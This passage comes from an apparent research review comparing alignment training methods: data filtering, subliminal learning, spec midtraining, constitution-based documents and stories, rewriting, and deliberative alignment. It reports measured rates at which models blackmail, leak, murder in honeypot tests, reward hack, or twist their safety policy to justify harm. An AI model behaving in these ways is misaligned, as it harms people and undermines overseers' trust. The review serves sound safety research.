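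Filtering raised the labels' agreement with the majority view of three people from 73.3% of 150 pairs to 84.6% of the 104 that remained, though the 95% intervals (66% to 80% and 76% to 90%) overlap. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first judge. The second judge rejected ten more pairs, but eight of them had labels that matched the majority view.

Chang and colleagues built their data to test other judge models and trained no student on it, so the 11-point improvement in labels does not measure improvement in a trained model. Whether cleaner labels produce a better student depends on how much harm the wrong labels were doing and whether the student can learn anything useful from the remaining examples.

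In Anthropic's honeypot experiment, the judge's filter worked as intended, leaving only examples with the right decision, but training on them lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried filtering by the score of the preference model that Anthropic used in RL, which performed even worse. They think the preference model, like Claude itself at the time, was poorly calibrated about how an AI should behave in such situations. If a scorer misjudges the same things as the teacher, selecting the answers it scores highest can preserve the faults that training should remove. SIGMA runs a similar risk because Qwen judges its own answers, although the judge also reads the spec and the rubric, which give it an independent standard.

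The same experiments suggest that filtering did not produce Anthropic's largest gains. Adding instructions made a large difference even though a similar filter on decisions was already in place, and the difficult-advice pipeline achieved the best result without a filter.

### Filtering pretraining text

Filtering has a stronger record when the aim is to keep a model from learning something. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing dangerous biological material from pretraining text produced models that resisted relearning it through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. But this result concerns what a model knows, and removing facts about pathogens doesn't teach it how to respond when someone asks it to deceive a colleague.

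In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing text can also improve behavior. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. For the filtered model, they used a list of blocked terms to flag 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including general discussion of AI and stories about hostile machines. They replaced these with repeats of other documents to keep the total amount of text the same.

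The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. On the main set of questions, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a second set, filtering lowered the rate from 40% to 22%. Random choice would give 50%, so the unfiltered model had only a weak preference for the aligned action, and filtering strengthened it.

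Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems worked much better, lowering the rate on the main questions to 9%. Tice and colleagues got comparable results when they combined the documents with filtering. Filtering therefore had an effect by itself but seems to have added little once the documents were included. An experiment that tested only the combination and then removed the filter would have found almost no contribution from filtering.

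This filter also differs from the others by removing a whole subject, including good examples. A filter that removed only stories of misbehaving AI might do better, though it would be harder to build.

### Traits that pass through a filter

Even a filter that works exactly as intended can miss something in the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from training data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment:

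1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every response that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a student on the rest without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student answers "cat" far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B. A judge that read the numbers would have no reason to reject them.

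The method is a form of context distillation. An instruction to be honest, or an unwanted trait in the teacher, could in principle influence a student through patterns in the teacher's answers that are unrelated to the instruction or trait. If this happened often, filtering would be a weak safeguard, and a reader who inspected the final dataset could miss the reason for a student's behaviour.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is too fragile for that. In the open models they studied, it depended on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights $W_0$ unchanged and learns a small addition to them:

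$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition, and the rank $r$ limits its complexity. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the team trained all of the model's weights. The best rank varied by animal. It was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, while a preference for dolphins never transferred. Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

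The effect also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training at rank 32 with its default system prompt, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested with no system prompt.

The reply doesn't explain the original results with GPT models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. But it makes subliminal transfer an unlikely explanation for SIGMA's SFT gains, since Zhang and colleagues trained all of Qwen's weights and tested it with different prompts. The risk of subliminal transfer is greater for developers who use LoRA and keep the same system prompt after release. They could check for it by training a second student on the same teacher's data about an unrelated subject and testing whether that student's behaviour also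 changes.

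## The view that subject matter counts for more than processing

Rewriting an answer or filtering a dataset changes the quality of the examples but not what they are about. If subject matter counts for more, a model that reads enough about how a good AI system behaves, and why, should improve even if nobody polishes the text much. Most of the evidence comes from synthetic documents, which have room for long explanations that would seem out of place in a conversation.

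### Model spec midtraining

Example conversations rarely show which principle explains the assistant's behavior. An assistant that refuses to open a colleague's private email might respect privacy, or it might only have learned to avoid email. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) address this by first training a model on documents that discuss its spec and the reasons for it, then fine-tuning it on conversations. The documents are meant to determine what the model learns from the conversations.

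Li and colleagues first tested the idea on preferences about cheese. The fine-tuning conversations expressed preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, that could come from either a concern for affordability or a fondness for American things. They wrote a spec for each explanation, trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, and then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The affordability copy then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the America copy endorsed more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Copies trained without the cheese conversations showed the intended value less strongly.

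Documents could produce this result in two ways. They might simply make the model more pro-American, whatever comes next, or they might change what it learns from the cheese. Only the second would help a developer who wants later training to generalise well. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* separates the two in an approximate reproduction on six models. If $T$ is how strongly a model expresses the value, the quantity of interest is

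$$I = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}}.$$

$I$ is positive when documents and conversations together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Of the 12 results (two values in each of six models), six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. In three models, the America documents worked better without the cheese conversations. Each result comes from a single training run, but the documents' influence on later learning looks much less reliable than the original experiment suggested.

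Li and colleagues then tried something closer to a real safety problem, writing a spec about self-preservation and loyalty to goals. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify bad means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning conversations were single exchanges, unlike the Agentic Misalignment scenarios used for testing.

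| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, misalignment rate (%) | Qwen3-32B, misalignment rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68 | 54 |
| Conversations with reasoning (deliberative alignment baseline) | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5 | 7 |

Compared with the SFT stage of deliberative alignment alone, adding documents lowered the rate by a further 43 points on Qwen2.5 but only seven on Qwen3, where the conversations had already produced most of the reduction. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reproduced the Qwen2.5 result, measuring 47.9% without documents and 3.3% with them in the released models, and 44% and 6% in its own training runs.

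On both models, training on documents and then on conversations without reasoning also beat training on conversations with reasoning. This could help developers who avoid training on a model's private reasoning so that it stays honest enough to monitor.

The documents' advantage shrinks as conversations become plentiful. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Documents helped at every size. To match the results without documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many conversations. Qwen3 needed 10 times as many if the conversations included reasoning and 60 times as many if they didn't. But with the largest sets of reasoning conversations, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment with or without the documents. Perhaps enough good conversations make the documents unnecessary, or perhaps the test was too easy to show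 a remaining difference. The answer matters to developers with large fine-tuning budgets, but these curves, with one training run per point, don't show which explanation is right.

### Reasons and extra rules

If subject matter is important, what the documents say about the principles should matter too. Li and colleagues compared three specs that shared the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one also explained the values behind each rule, and one split each rule into many subrules, which made it about as long as the version with explanations. They used the same amount of training data for all three.

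Explanations and subrules both lowered the misalignment rate compared with the bare rules. Since the amount of training text was the same, the improvement must come from its richer content. Explanations also did the most to reduce what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy in its reasoning to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and zero.

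This is a plausible benefit of giving reasons, because a model that has learned a rule's purpose has less room to misinterpret the rule. It doesn't settle the wider dispute between values and rules. In SIGMA's comparison of specs, where the teacher read the spec while writing answers, a spec based on detailed rules did about as well as one based on values. Both experiments suggest that a spec needs to include more than the bare wording of its rules, and that the extra material can be either values or more detailed rules.

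### Anthropic's documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4 treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in fiction often do. If so, training on better fiction might help. They generated 14 million tokens of stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, trained a base model on them, then fine-tuned it on general conversations. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other honeypots, but the overall misalignment rate across these tests fell.

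A larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The most useful stories may have been those about what the team calls good "mental health". In these stories, of which there were about 12,000 (30 million tokens), an AI character sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation, and the narration describes its thoughts. Adding them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The team doesn't know whether the psychological theme matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have the same effect.

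Documents take many tokens to produce this improvement. The blackmail rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, more than a hundred times the size of the difficult-advice dataset, which brought Claude Sonnet 4 close to zero on a different average of tests. However, the documents were used in a harder setting, to train a base model that then received only general fine-tuning.

The documents' form mattered as well as their subject. The best ones either imitated ordinary web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, as a student might write about their country's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents were less effective when they simply described Claude as an AI that follows the constitution, or claimed that AIs which follow one part of it follow the rest.

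In another comparison, the team turned each document into a conversation in which the assistant answers a user's question with the document's content. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution more accurately and invented less about it than models trained on the conversations. The team suggests that a model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas the conversations may teach it that the assistant makes things up when asked about itself. The difference was much smaller on open-ended questions about values. The comparison measured knowledge of the constitution, so it doesn't show that documents prevent blackmail better than conversations with the same content.

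Among the experimental models, those that scored higher on factual recall of the constitution also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so they had learned a lot about Claude's character without fully identifying with it. This gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

To test whether the effect would last, the team trained four versions of a small model with RL on harmlessness tasks. Before RL, one version had only general fine-tuning, one had the constitutional documents followed by the same fine-tuning, and two had the documents followed by better alignment conversations. The advantage from the documents and conversations persisted through RL, both on the constitution tests and on a light version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. This is good evidence that the effect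 lasts, though the RL encouraged the same kind of behavior as the documents.

These results don't show that processing is unimportant, because the team compared types of document that had already been rewritten and filtered, rather than comparing first drafts with rewrites. The team's difficult-advice experiment is evidence against the simplest version of the subject-matter view, because the drafts and rewrites covered the same dilemmas but only the rewrites helped much.

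### Content and structure in a larger model

Desiree Cho and colleagues state the view most clearly in a 2026 study, which the University of Oxford summarises in *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a 394-million-token corpus based on Anthropic's constitution, mixed it evenly with ordinary pretraining text, and used the mixture to midtrain Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter base model.

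The experiment varied two features of the corpus in a 2×2 design:

| | No reasoning block | Reasoning block |
|---|---|---|
| **Values in random order** | Documents only | Documents with explicit reasoning |
| **Foundational values first** | Ordered documents | Ordered documents with explicit reasoning |

The team extracted 40 values from the constitution. To order them, it calculated how similar the text about each value was to the text about the others, and treated the most central values, such as avoiding harm, as foundational. A fifth model, the control, received only ordinary text.

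The team tested every model after midtraining, after SFT, and after further fine-tuning on arithmetic problems. On average, the four constitutional models blackmailed less than the control at each stage, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points. SFT made all the models blackmail more. The constitutional models also did better than the control on new questions about AI safety.

Other gains disappeared after SFT. Right after midtraining, the constitutional models had also done better when a user pressed them over two turns, when values conflicted, and on a test of whether they behaved differently when monitored. Cho and colleagues suggest that midtraining gives a model better default behaviour without making it much better at resisting pressure.

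Cho and colleagues conclude that the presence of constitutional content matters more than its structure, because neither the order of the values nor the reasoning blocks made a lasting difference on most tests. But order and reasoning blocks are only two features of structure, and neither is the same as document quality. A model might learn equally well from documents in any order and still learn much more from good documents than from careless ones. The team also says its reasoning blocks may not have been precise enough to give the model anything different to learn.

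The experiment didn't include a model trained on the same content through fine-tuning conversations, so it can't show that midtraining has any advantage over putting the constitution into SFT. The control's training also included no extra text about AI conduct, good or bad, so comparing against it can't separate the effect of good principles from the effect of training on a lot of text about the subject.

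### When documents about bad AI work too

Tice and colleagues trained models on documents about AI systems that behave well and on documents about AI systems that choose badly. The documents about well-behaved systems lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the main questions, and from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents. The documents about systems that choose badly raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the main questions and made no difference on the others.

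The good documents kept their advantage after SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model with no added documents. Surprisingly, the model trained on the bad documents also ended up better aligned than the one with no added documents, though less so than the one trained on the good documents. The team suggests that early training on bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to remove.

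OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) follows this up in a model about the size of o4-mini. The team midtrained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good documents and another on the same amount of the bad ones, and left a third copy without either. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The team left safety training out of this later stage so that it wouldn't hide the documents' effect.

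The results depended on how closely a test resembled the documents:

- On multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the good documents led to the best scores and the bad documents to the worst, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study.
- On chat tests, the two sets of documents usually led to similar scores, and both did at least as well as no documents. Good documents did better on blackmail. Bad documents did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs affecting human well-being.
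- On agentic tests, which covered covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the average scores of the three models did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that the documents may work by making alignment more salient, so that the model more readily treats a situation as one where alignment is at stake. On this explanation, a story about an AI that hides a security flaw draws as much attention to honesty as a story about one that reports it. RL might then teach good behaviour more efficiently, because the model already recognises that alignment is at stake. Subject matter would count, but the moral of the story would hardly matter, which may be unhelpful to a developer who wants the stories themselves to teach good behaviour.

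The experiment doesn't establish this. The third copy skipped midtraining, so some of the other copies' advantage on chat tests could come from training on more text, regardless of topic. A fourth copy trained on 340 million tokens about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would have been a useful control. OpenAI also notes that the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests, which would raise their scores without improving their conduct elsewhere.

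Documents on the same topic can push models in opposite directions, so salience can't be the whole explanation. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* describes a fictional world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. In one set of documents, the clerks follow a charter that shares work fairly, while in the other they choose the cheapest crew. Both sets used the same plan of titles, audiences and formats, so almost the only difference between them was the clerks' aim.

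The researchers fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air models on 8,192 cases where the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the two led to different choices. The model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model that had read about cost chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Here the content of the documents clearly determined what the models did. But changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples to favour the opposite aim reduced those figures to 13% and 46%. The first model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

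### Why the experiments disagree

The main studies differ in their documents and in the training that followed them.

| Study | Documents | Training afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Discussion of a spec and its reasons | SFT on conversations that follow the spec | Misalignment from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Discussion of a constitution, and stories | General SFT; RL for harmlessness in a further experiment | Blackmail from 65% to 19%; gains persisted in the RL experiment |
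| Cho and colleagues | Text based on a constitution | SFT, then arithmetic | Blackmail about 18 points below the control |
| Tice and colleagues | AI systems making good choices | SFT and DPO, including safety examples | 9% misaligned choices, against 34% without documents |
| OpenAI | AI systems making good choices | SFT and RL for reasoning, with no safety training | No consistent advantage over documents about bad choices |

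OpenAI's result may be partly due to its documents, which were fictional scenarios in which an AI makes a choice, while Anthropic, Li and Cho used text that discusses principles more directly. But discussion without examples can also have a weak effect. In the trading world, a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters followed the charter in 22% of test cases with no charter documents and in 65% with the usual mixture, about half of which worked through a specific case. When the researchers replaced the worked cases with general descriptions, the figure fell to 37%. Documents may therefore need both the principle and some examples of applying it, which would make them somewhat more like fine-tuning data than the subject-matter view implies.

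Timing seems less important. Tice and colleagues added good documents throughout pretraining in one model and only in the last 1% of training in another. After post-training, the first model's misalignment rate was 13.2% and the second's was 15.2%, although the first had read about ten times as many synthetic tokens. Li and colleagues got their largest safety gains from Qwen models that had already learned to follow instructions, so their documents came later than the word "midtraining" suggests. OpenAI's choice of stage is unlikely to explain its result by itself, though OpenAI also trained on the documents alone, while several of the other teams mixed in ordinary text.

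The training that comes afterwards probably matters more. In Anthropic's experiment, RL rewarded the kind of behaviour the documents described. In OpenAI's, it rewarded correct answers to maths and coding problems, and nothing in the training encouraged the model to use what it had read about good conduct. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* found a similar difference in a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. With SFT on ambiguous cases, reading about the charter made the model 34 points more likely to follow it. With RL on the same cases, and no reasoning before the answer, the difference was 8 points. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

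The choice of test also makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Li, Kutasov and Cho all report their most striking gains on blackmail or similar scenarios, and blackmail is one of the few tests where OpenAI's good documents did better than its bad ones. An improvement on blackmail tests may be weak evidence that a model will break rules covertly or cheat on code less often.

Documents may also be better at creating new associations than at breaking old ones. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward by cheating, for instance by making a program exit before any test can fail. Models that learn to do this in RL often become misaligned in other ways. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model came to approve of reward hacking, even under hostile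 questioning. But after it learned to cheat in RL, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

When the documents instead linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, models that learned to cheat did adopt those stances. Models also have no earlier associations with cheese preferences or fictional charters, which could be why documents work so well in those cases. This doesn't explain every result. Models presumably already have many associations between threatened AI systems and blackmail, yet Anthropic's documents reduced blackmail considerably.

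Some of the disagreement may result from settings that nobody yet understands well. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* used documents to teach a 120-billion-parameter model that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a specially marked context, so that later training on harmful advice would do less damage elsewhere. Documents about deception or malicious users worked even though the later training was about medical, financial and sporting risks. With a mixture of topics, misalignment outside the training subjects was 17%, compared with 41% for a model given the same prompts but no such documents. The method did not work reliably in 30-billion and 550-billion-parameter models from the same family, and a plain instruction in the training prompt was about as effective.

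The evidence is mixed on whether adding documents helps a developer who already has good alignment conversations. Li and colleagues found a large benefit except where conversations were most plentiful. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents and then on conversations, and reports that the conversations effectively instilled the intended traits, even in situations unlike the training data. Jose and Stastny cite a study by Khursheed and colleagues, who tried to limit the misalignment caused by training a model only to be helpful. Adding documents to constitutional conversations did not improve alignment, and the models showed more misbehaviour that appeared only under certain conditions.

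## Whether the rewrite, the principles or the writer does the work

The five views disagree most sharply about Anthropic's rewrite step. After training on difficult advice, the misalignment rate was 19% without the rewrite and about 1% with it. But the rewrite changes several things at once, and experiments that come closer to separating their effects don't all favour rewriting.

### What the rewrite step adds

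In the rewrite step, a new instance of Claude reads the whole conversation as an outside reader and makes a second attempt at each answer, with the relevant section of the constitution in view. The ablation by Kutasov and colleagues removed the whole step, so any part of it could be responsible for the 18-point difference.

The drafting and rewriting steps may also have used different principles. According to the appendix, the drafting model's instructions included a part of the constitution about being safe, while the rewriter received the section relevant to the conversation. If those were different texts, a single draft written with the more relevant section might have worked as well as a rewrite.

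Kutasov and colleagues report none of the following comparisons, which would separate the possibilities.

| Missing version of the dataset | What it would test |
|---|---|
| A new instance rewrites the draft without the constitution | Whether the rewriter needs the principles |
| The drafting instance rewrites its own answer, with the constitution | Whether the new instance matters |
| A new instance answers from scratch, with the constitution but no draft | Whether the draft matters |
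| A new instance rewrites drafts written without guidance | Whether the rewriter needs a good draft |
| A different model does the rewriting | Whether the choice of writer matters |

Testing a rewrite without principles would be the most informative experiment. If it also brought the rate close to 1%, the constitution would have contributed little to the gain from this step. If the rate stayed near 19%, it would remain to be explained why the constitution helped the rewriter so much more than the drafter.

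Lowet and Kurzeja changed the principles but kept the same writer. Claude Opus 5 wrote two collections of about 18,000 documents through nearly identical pipelines, one using Claude's constitution and the other using a handbook on careful work that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote to contain nothing about values. Compared with having no add-on, a small Qwen model was better at resisting attempts to extract harmful answers with add-ons trained on the constitution documents, and worse with add-ons trained on the handbook documents.

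Text from a strong, well-behaved writer isn't enough by itself, and in this case it did damage when the values were missing. The result doesn't show where in the pipeline the constitution mattered, because it shaped the scenarios, the answers and the scoring.

There is better evidence that it matters whose mistake a model thinks it is reading. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a model's own answer or in the user's message. When a model's answer already states that 1 + 1 is 3, the model may simply stop there, but it corrects a user who writes the same thing. Tsui defines the blind spot as

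$$B = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's answer})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, which was both teacher and student in Anthropic's experiment. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3%, so in most cases they were able to correct the error. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports a related effect in AI agents, which were more likely to explicitly reject a false claim from their own reasoning when it was presented as if it came from elsewhere. Telling the agents to distrust themselves did not have this effect.

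A new instance that reads a draft as someone else's work could benefit in the same way. But Tsui's main tests used planted errors in problems with definite answers, and a thin explanation in ethical advice is a less definite fault than a wrong sum. When Tsui tested errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them after the switch.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) separated the effect of a second look from that of a fresh one. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

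| Review | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 27.1 |
| New session, with the original request | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 21.7 |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically clear. A second review in the same session brought no improvement, but a single review in the same session did about as well as one in a new session. Anthropic's rewriter sees both the original prompt and the draft, so it most resembles the third row. These results give little reason to attribute most of the 18-point drop to using a new instance, though Song measured how well errors were found and did not train a student model on the corrected work.

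### Guidance at 3% and at 19%

Two results in Anthropic's report suggest that each stage's contribution isn't fixed. In both, the teacher wrote with guidance in its system prompt, and the answers weren't rewritten. The honeypot data reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%, while the difficult-advice data left it at 19%.

| Scenarios | Guidance while drafting | Rewrite | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
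| Honeypots | None | No | 15% |
| Honeypots | Short instruction | No | About 3% |
| Difficult advice | Part of the constitution | No | 19% |
| Difficult advice | Part of the constitution | Yes | About 1% |

With honeypot data, guidance lowered the rate by 12 percentage points, from 15% to 3%. If it lowered the rate by 12 points on every dataset, training on unguided advice drafts would have produced a rate of 31%, well above the untrained model's 22%. If it always cut the rate to a fifth, those drafts would have produced 95%. Neither rate is believable. The rewrite can't always remove a fixed number of points either, since it removed 18 on difficult advice and the guided honeypot data had only 3 left to remove.

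So the value of a stage seems to depend on the rest of the pipeline. The two datasets differ in too many ways to show what it depends on:

- The honeypot dataset was about ten times larger and much closer to the tests.
- A judge removed honeypot answers that gave in to temptation. The advice pipeline lists no such filter.
- The 3% belongs to the best of seven instructions, so some of its lead over the others may be luck. Kutasov and colleagues describe no similar search for the advice guidance.
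- The best instruction told the model to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, which is almost exactly what the tests measure. The constitutional text may have been less direct.

Size and resemblance to the tests can't be the whole explanation, because the rewritten advice dataset was just as small and as unlike the tests, and it still worked. But a student model trained on thousands of near copies of the test may learn enough from mediocre explanations, while one trained on a tenth as much data, all about other people's dilemmas, may need much better ones.

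Two more datasets would make the comparison much clearer. One would contain rewritten versions of the unguided honeypot answers, and the other would contain advice drafts with neither guidance nor rewriting. The second would also show whether guidance had any effect on the advice data.

### Revising against a spec or writing with it

Zhang and colleagues compared revision and guidance more evenly by training copies of Qwen 3.6-27B with the same spec, 14,976 prompts and training settings. In their version of Constitutional AI, Qwen answered without the spec, critiqued its reasoning and answer against the spec, and then revised both. In their version of deliberative alignment, Qwen wrote one answer with the spec in view and did not revise it.

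| Test | Starting model | Constitutional AI | Deliberative alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Misalignment, average (%) | 79.1 | 35.3 | 11.6 |
| Blackmail (%) | 92.3 | 22.3 | 30.0 |
| Leaking (%) | 73.3 | 40.3 | 2.7 |
| Murder (%) | 71.7 | 43.3 | 2.0 |
| AgentHarm harm score | 22.6 | 26.0 | 15.5 |
| AgentHarm benign score | 76.6 | 78.3 | 71.8 |
| InstrumentalEval (%) | 56.6 | 50.0 | 22.4 |

Reading the spec before answering (deliberative alignment) worked much better on average than revising answers (Constitutional AI). Revision lowered Agentic Misalignment scores about two-thirds as much and had no clear effect on InstrumentalEval or on compliance with harmful orders. Deliberative alignment's lower harm score may partly reflect general reluctance, since its student model also completed less of the harmless work. The combined AgentHarm scores are almost equal, at 76.1 for Constitutional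 AI and 77.6 for deliberative alignment.

Revision did better on the blackmail test alone. The 95% intervals overlap slightly (about 18% to 27% for Constitutional AI and 25% to 35% for deliberative alignment), and the result could be a quirk of the one story in the test. But a team that tested only blackmail, one of the three honeypots in Anthropic's average, would have ranked the two methods the other way round.

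SIGMA's ranking doesn't contradict Anthropic's ablation, because the ablation measures what a rewrite adds to drafts that already had guidance, while SIGMA compares revising unguided drafts with writing guided ones. SIGMA doesn't test revising guided drafts. Zhang and colleagues could connect the two experiments by revising their deliberative alignment answers and training another student on the revised versions.

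### Revision, judging and a stronger writer

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of answers to the same 32,000 general prompts and varied how the better answer in each pair was produced. GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model, either revised one of Llama's answers (a method the team calls CLAIR), picked the better of two Llama answers, or wrote a new answer to pair with Llama's.

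They trained Llama with four methods that use both answers in a pair, and with plain SFT on the preferred answers. The table gives the improvement in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Before training, Llama scored about 41% on each of two editions of the benchmark.

| Source of the preferred answer | June edition, best method | June edition, SFT | August edition, best method | August edition, SFT |
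|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revises Llama's answer | 7.65 | 0.95 | 5.95 | 2.70 |
| GPT-4 Turbo picks the better Llama answer | 4.65 | 0.65 | 5.35 | 4.20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo writes a new answer | 2.45 | 2.45 | 5.05 | 5.05 |

With the best training method, the revised data scored highest on both editions, though its lead on the August questions was small. With SFT, the new answers from GPT-4 Turbo beat the revisions on both. Each figure comes from the best of 18 checkpoints in a training run, so it overstates typical performance. The revised data's gain was 7.65 points at the best checkpoint but 2.93 points when averaged over the checkpoints.

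D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the advantage of revision to the similarity between the original and revised answers. A revised answer shared 43% of its tokens with the original, compared with 24% for a new answer from GPT-4 Turbo. A model trained on pairs learns from every difference between the preferred and rejected answers, including irrelevant ones such as tone. When the answers are nearly the same, most of the remaining differences are improvements. Training on pairs with new GPT-4 Turbo answers often made Llama worse. With DPO, even the best checkpoint lost 5 points on the June questions.

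That mechanism can't explain Anthropic's result, because SFT never shows the student the rejected draft. If results on general ability carry over to conduct, a strong model's fresh answer should be at least as good for SFT as its revision of a weaker model's answer. But Claude was revising drafts from the same model, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured knowledge and reasoning rather than conduct.

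Google DeepMind's team tried preference pairs for alignment, with the rejected answer in each pair coming from a teacher without the desired trait in its prompt. This sometimes worked slightly better than SFT, but not consistently, and the team decided it wasn't worth the extra trouble.

The choice of writer can also affect which traits a model picks up. Epifano cites preliminary work by Engels and Nanda (2026) on a version of Gemini that had picked up three traits from a teacher's answers during fine-tuning. Replacing that teacher's answers to a small set of prompts with another teacher's removed two of the traits, while dropping those prompts had almost no effect.

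### Reasons and correct actions

The honeypot results suggested that students learn more from reasons than from correct decisions alone, which could also account for the 3% and the 19%. If an assistant is tempted to sabotage a rival but has been told that it opposes deception, it has to explain why it won't. But an adviser can recommend a sensible way to settle a copyright dispute without mentioning any principle, so the rewriter may have added the missing explanation.

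SIGMA's comparison complicates this account, because the Constitutional AI student did much worse on leaking and murder even though it trained on revised reasoning as well as revised answers. The kind of reasoning may matter. In deliberative alignment, Qwen worked through what each relevant clause required before deciding, whereas in Constitutional AI it had already decided, and the revision had to repair reasoning that may have been leading to a different decision.

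Research on moral self-correction gives another reason for doubt. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) cites evidence that models don't understand why they make their corrections, since they can't reliably identify which group an answer stereotypes or which of their outputs is less toxic. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that such corrections are superficial, meaning that they barely change signs of immorality in a model's internal activity, but finds that they still improve the output. A rewriter may therefore improve an answer without fully understanding why the new version is better. A student could still benefit, because SFT passes on only the text.

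The direct test is to delete the explanations from the rewritten advice and keep the recommendations. If the misalignment rate stayed near 1%, the explanations would not be what made the rewrite work.

### The gap between judging and writing

Google DeepMind's team suggests that critique may be easier than generation. This is true of some kinds of problem. For example, it is hard to find a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start, but checking a proposed route is quick. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones while its probability of producing a correct answer rises by no more than a constant factor. If that probability starts close to zero, the model can learn to judge answers well and still almost never produce a correct one.

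*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports experiments in which small Phi and Llama models were generally better at judging solutions, mostly to mathematics problems, than at producing them. The models improved when trained on their own selected answers, and progress slowed as this gap narrowed. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to solve problems did not make it better at checking its solutions, but training it only to check them made it better at solving.

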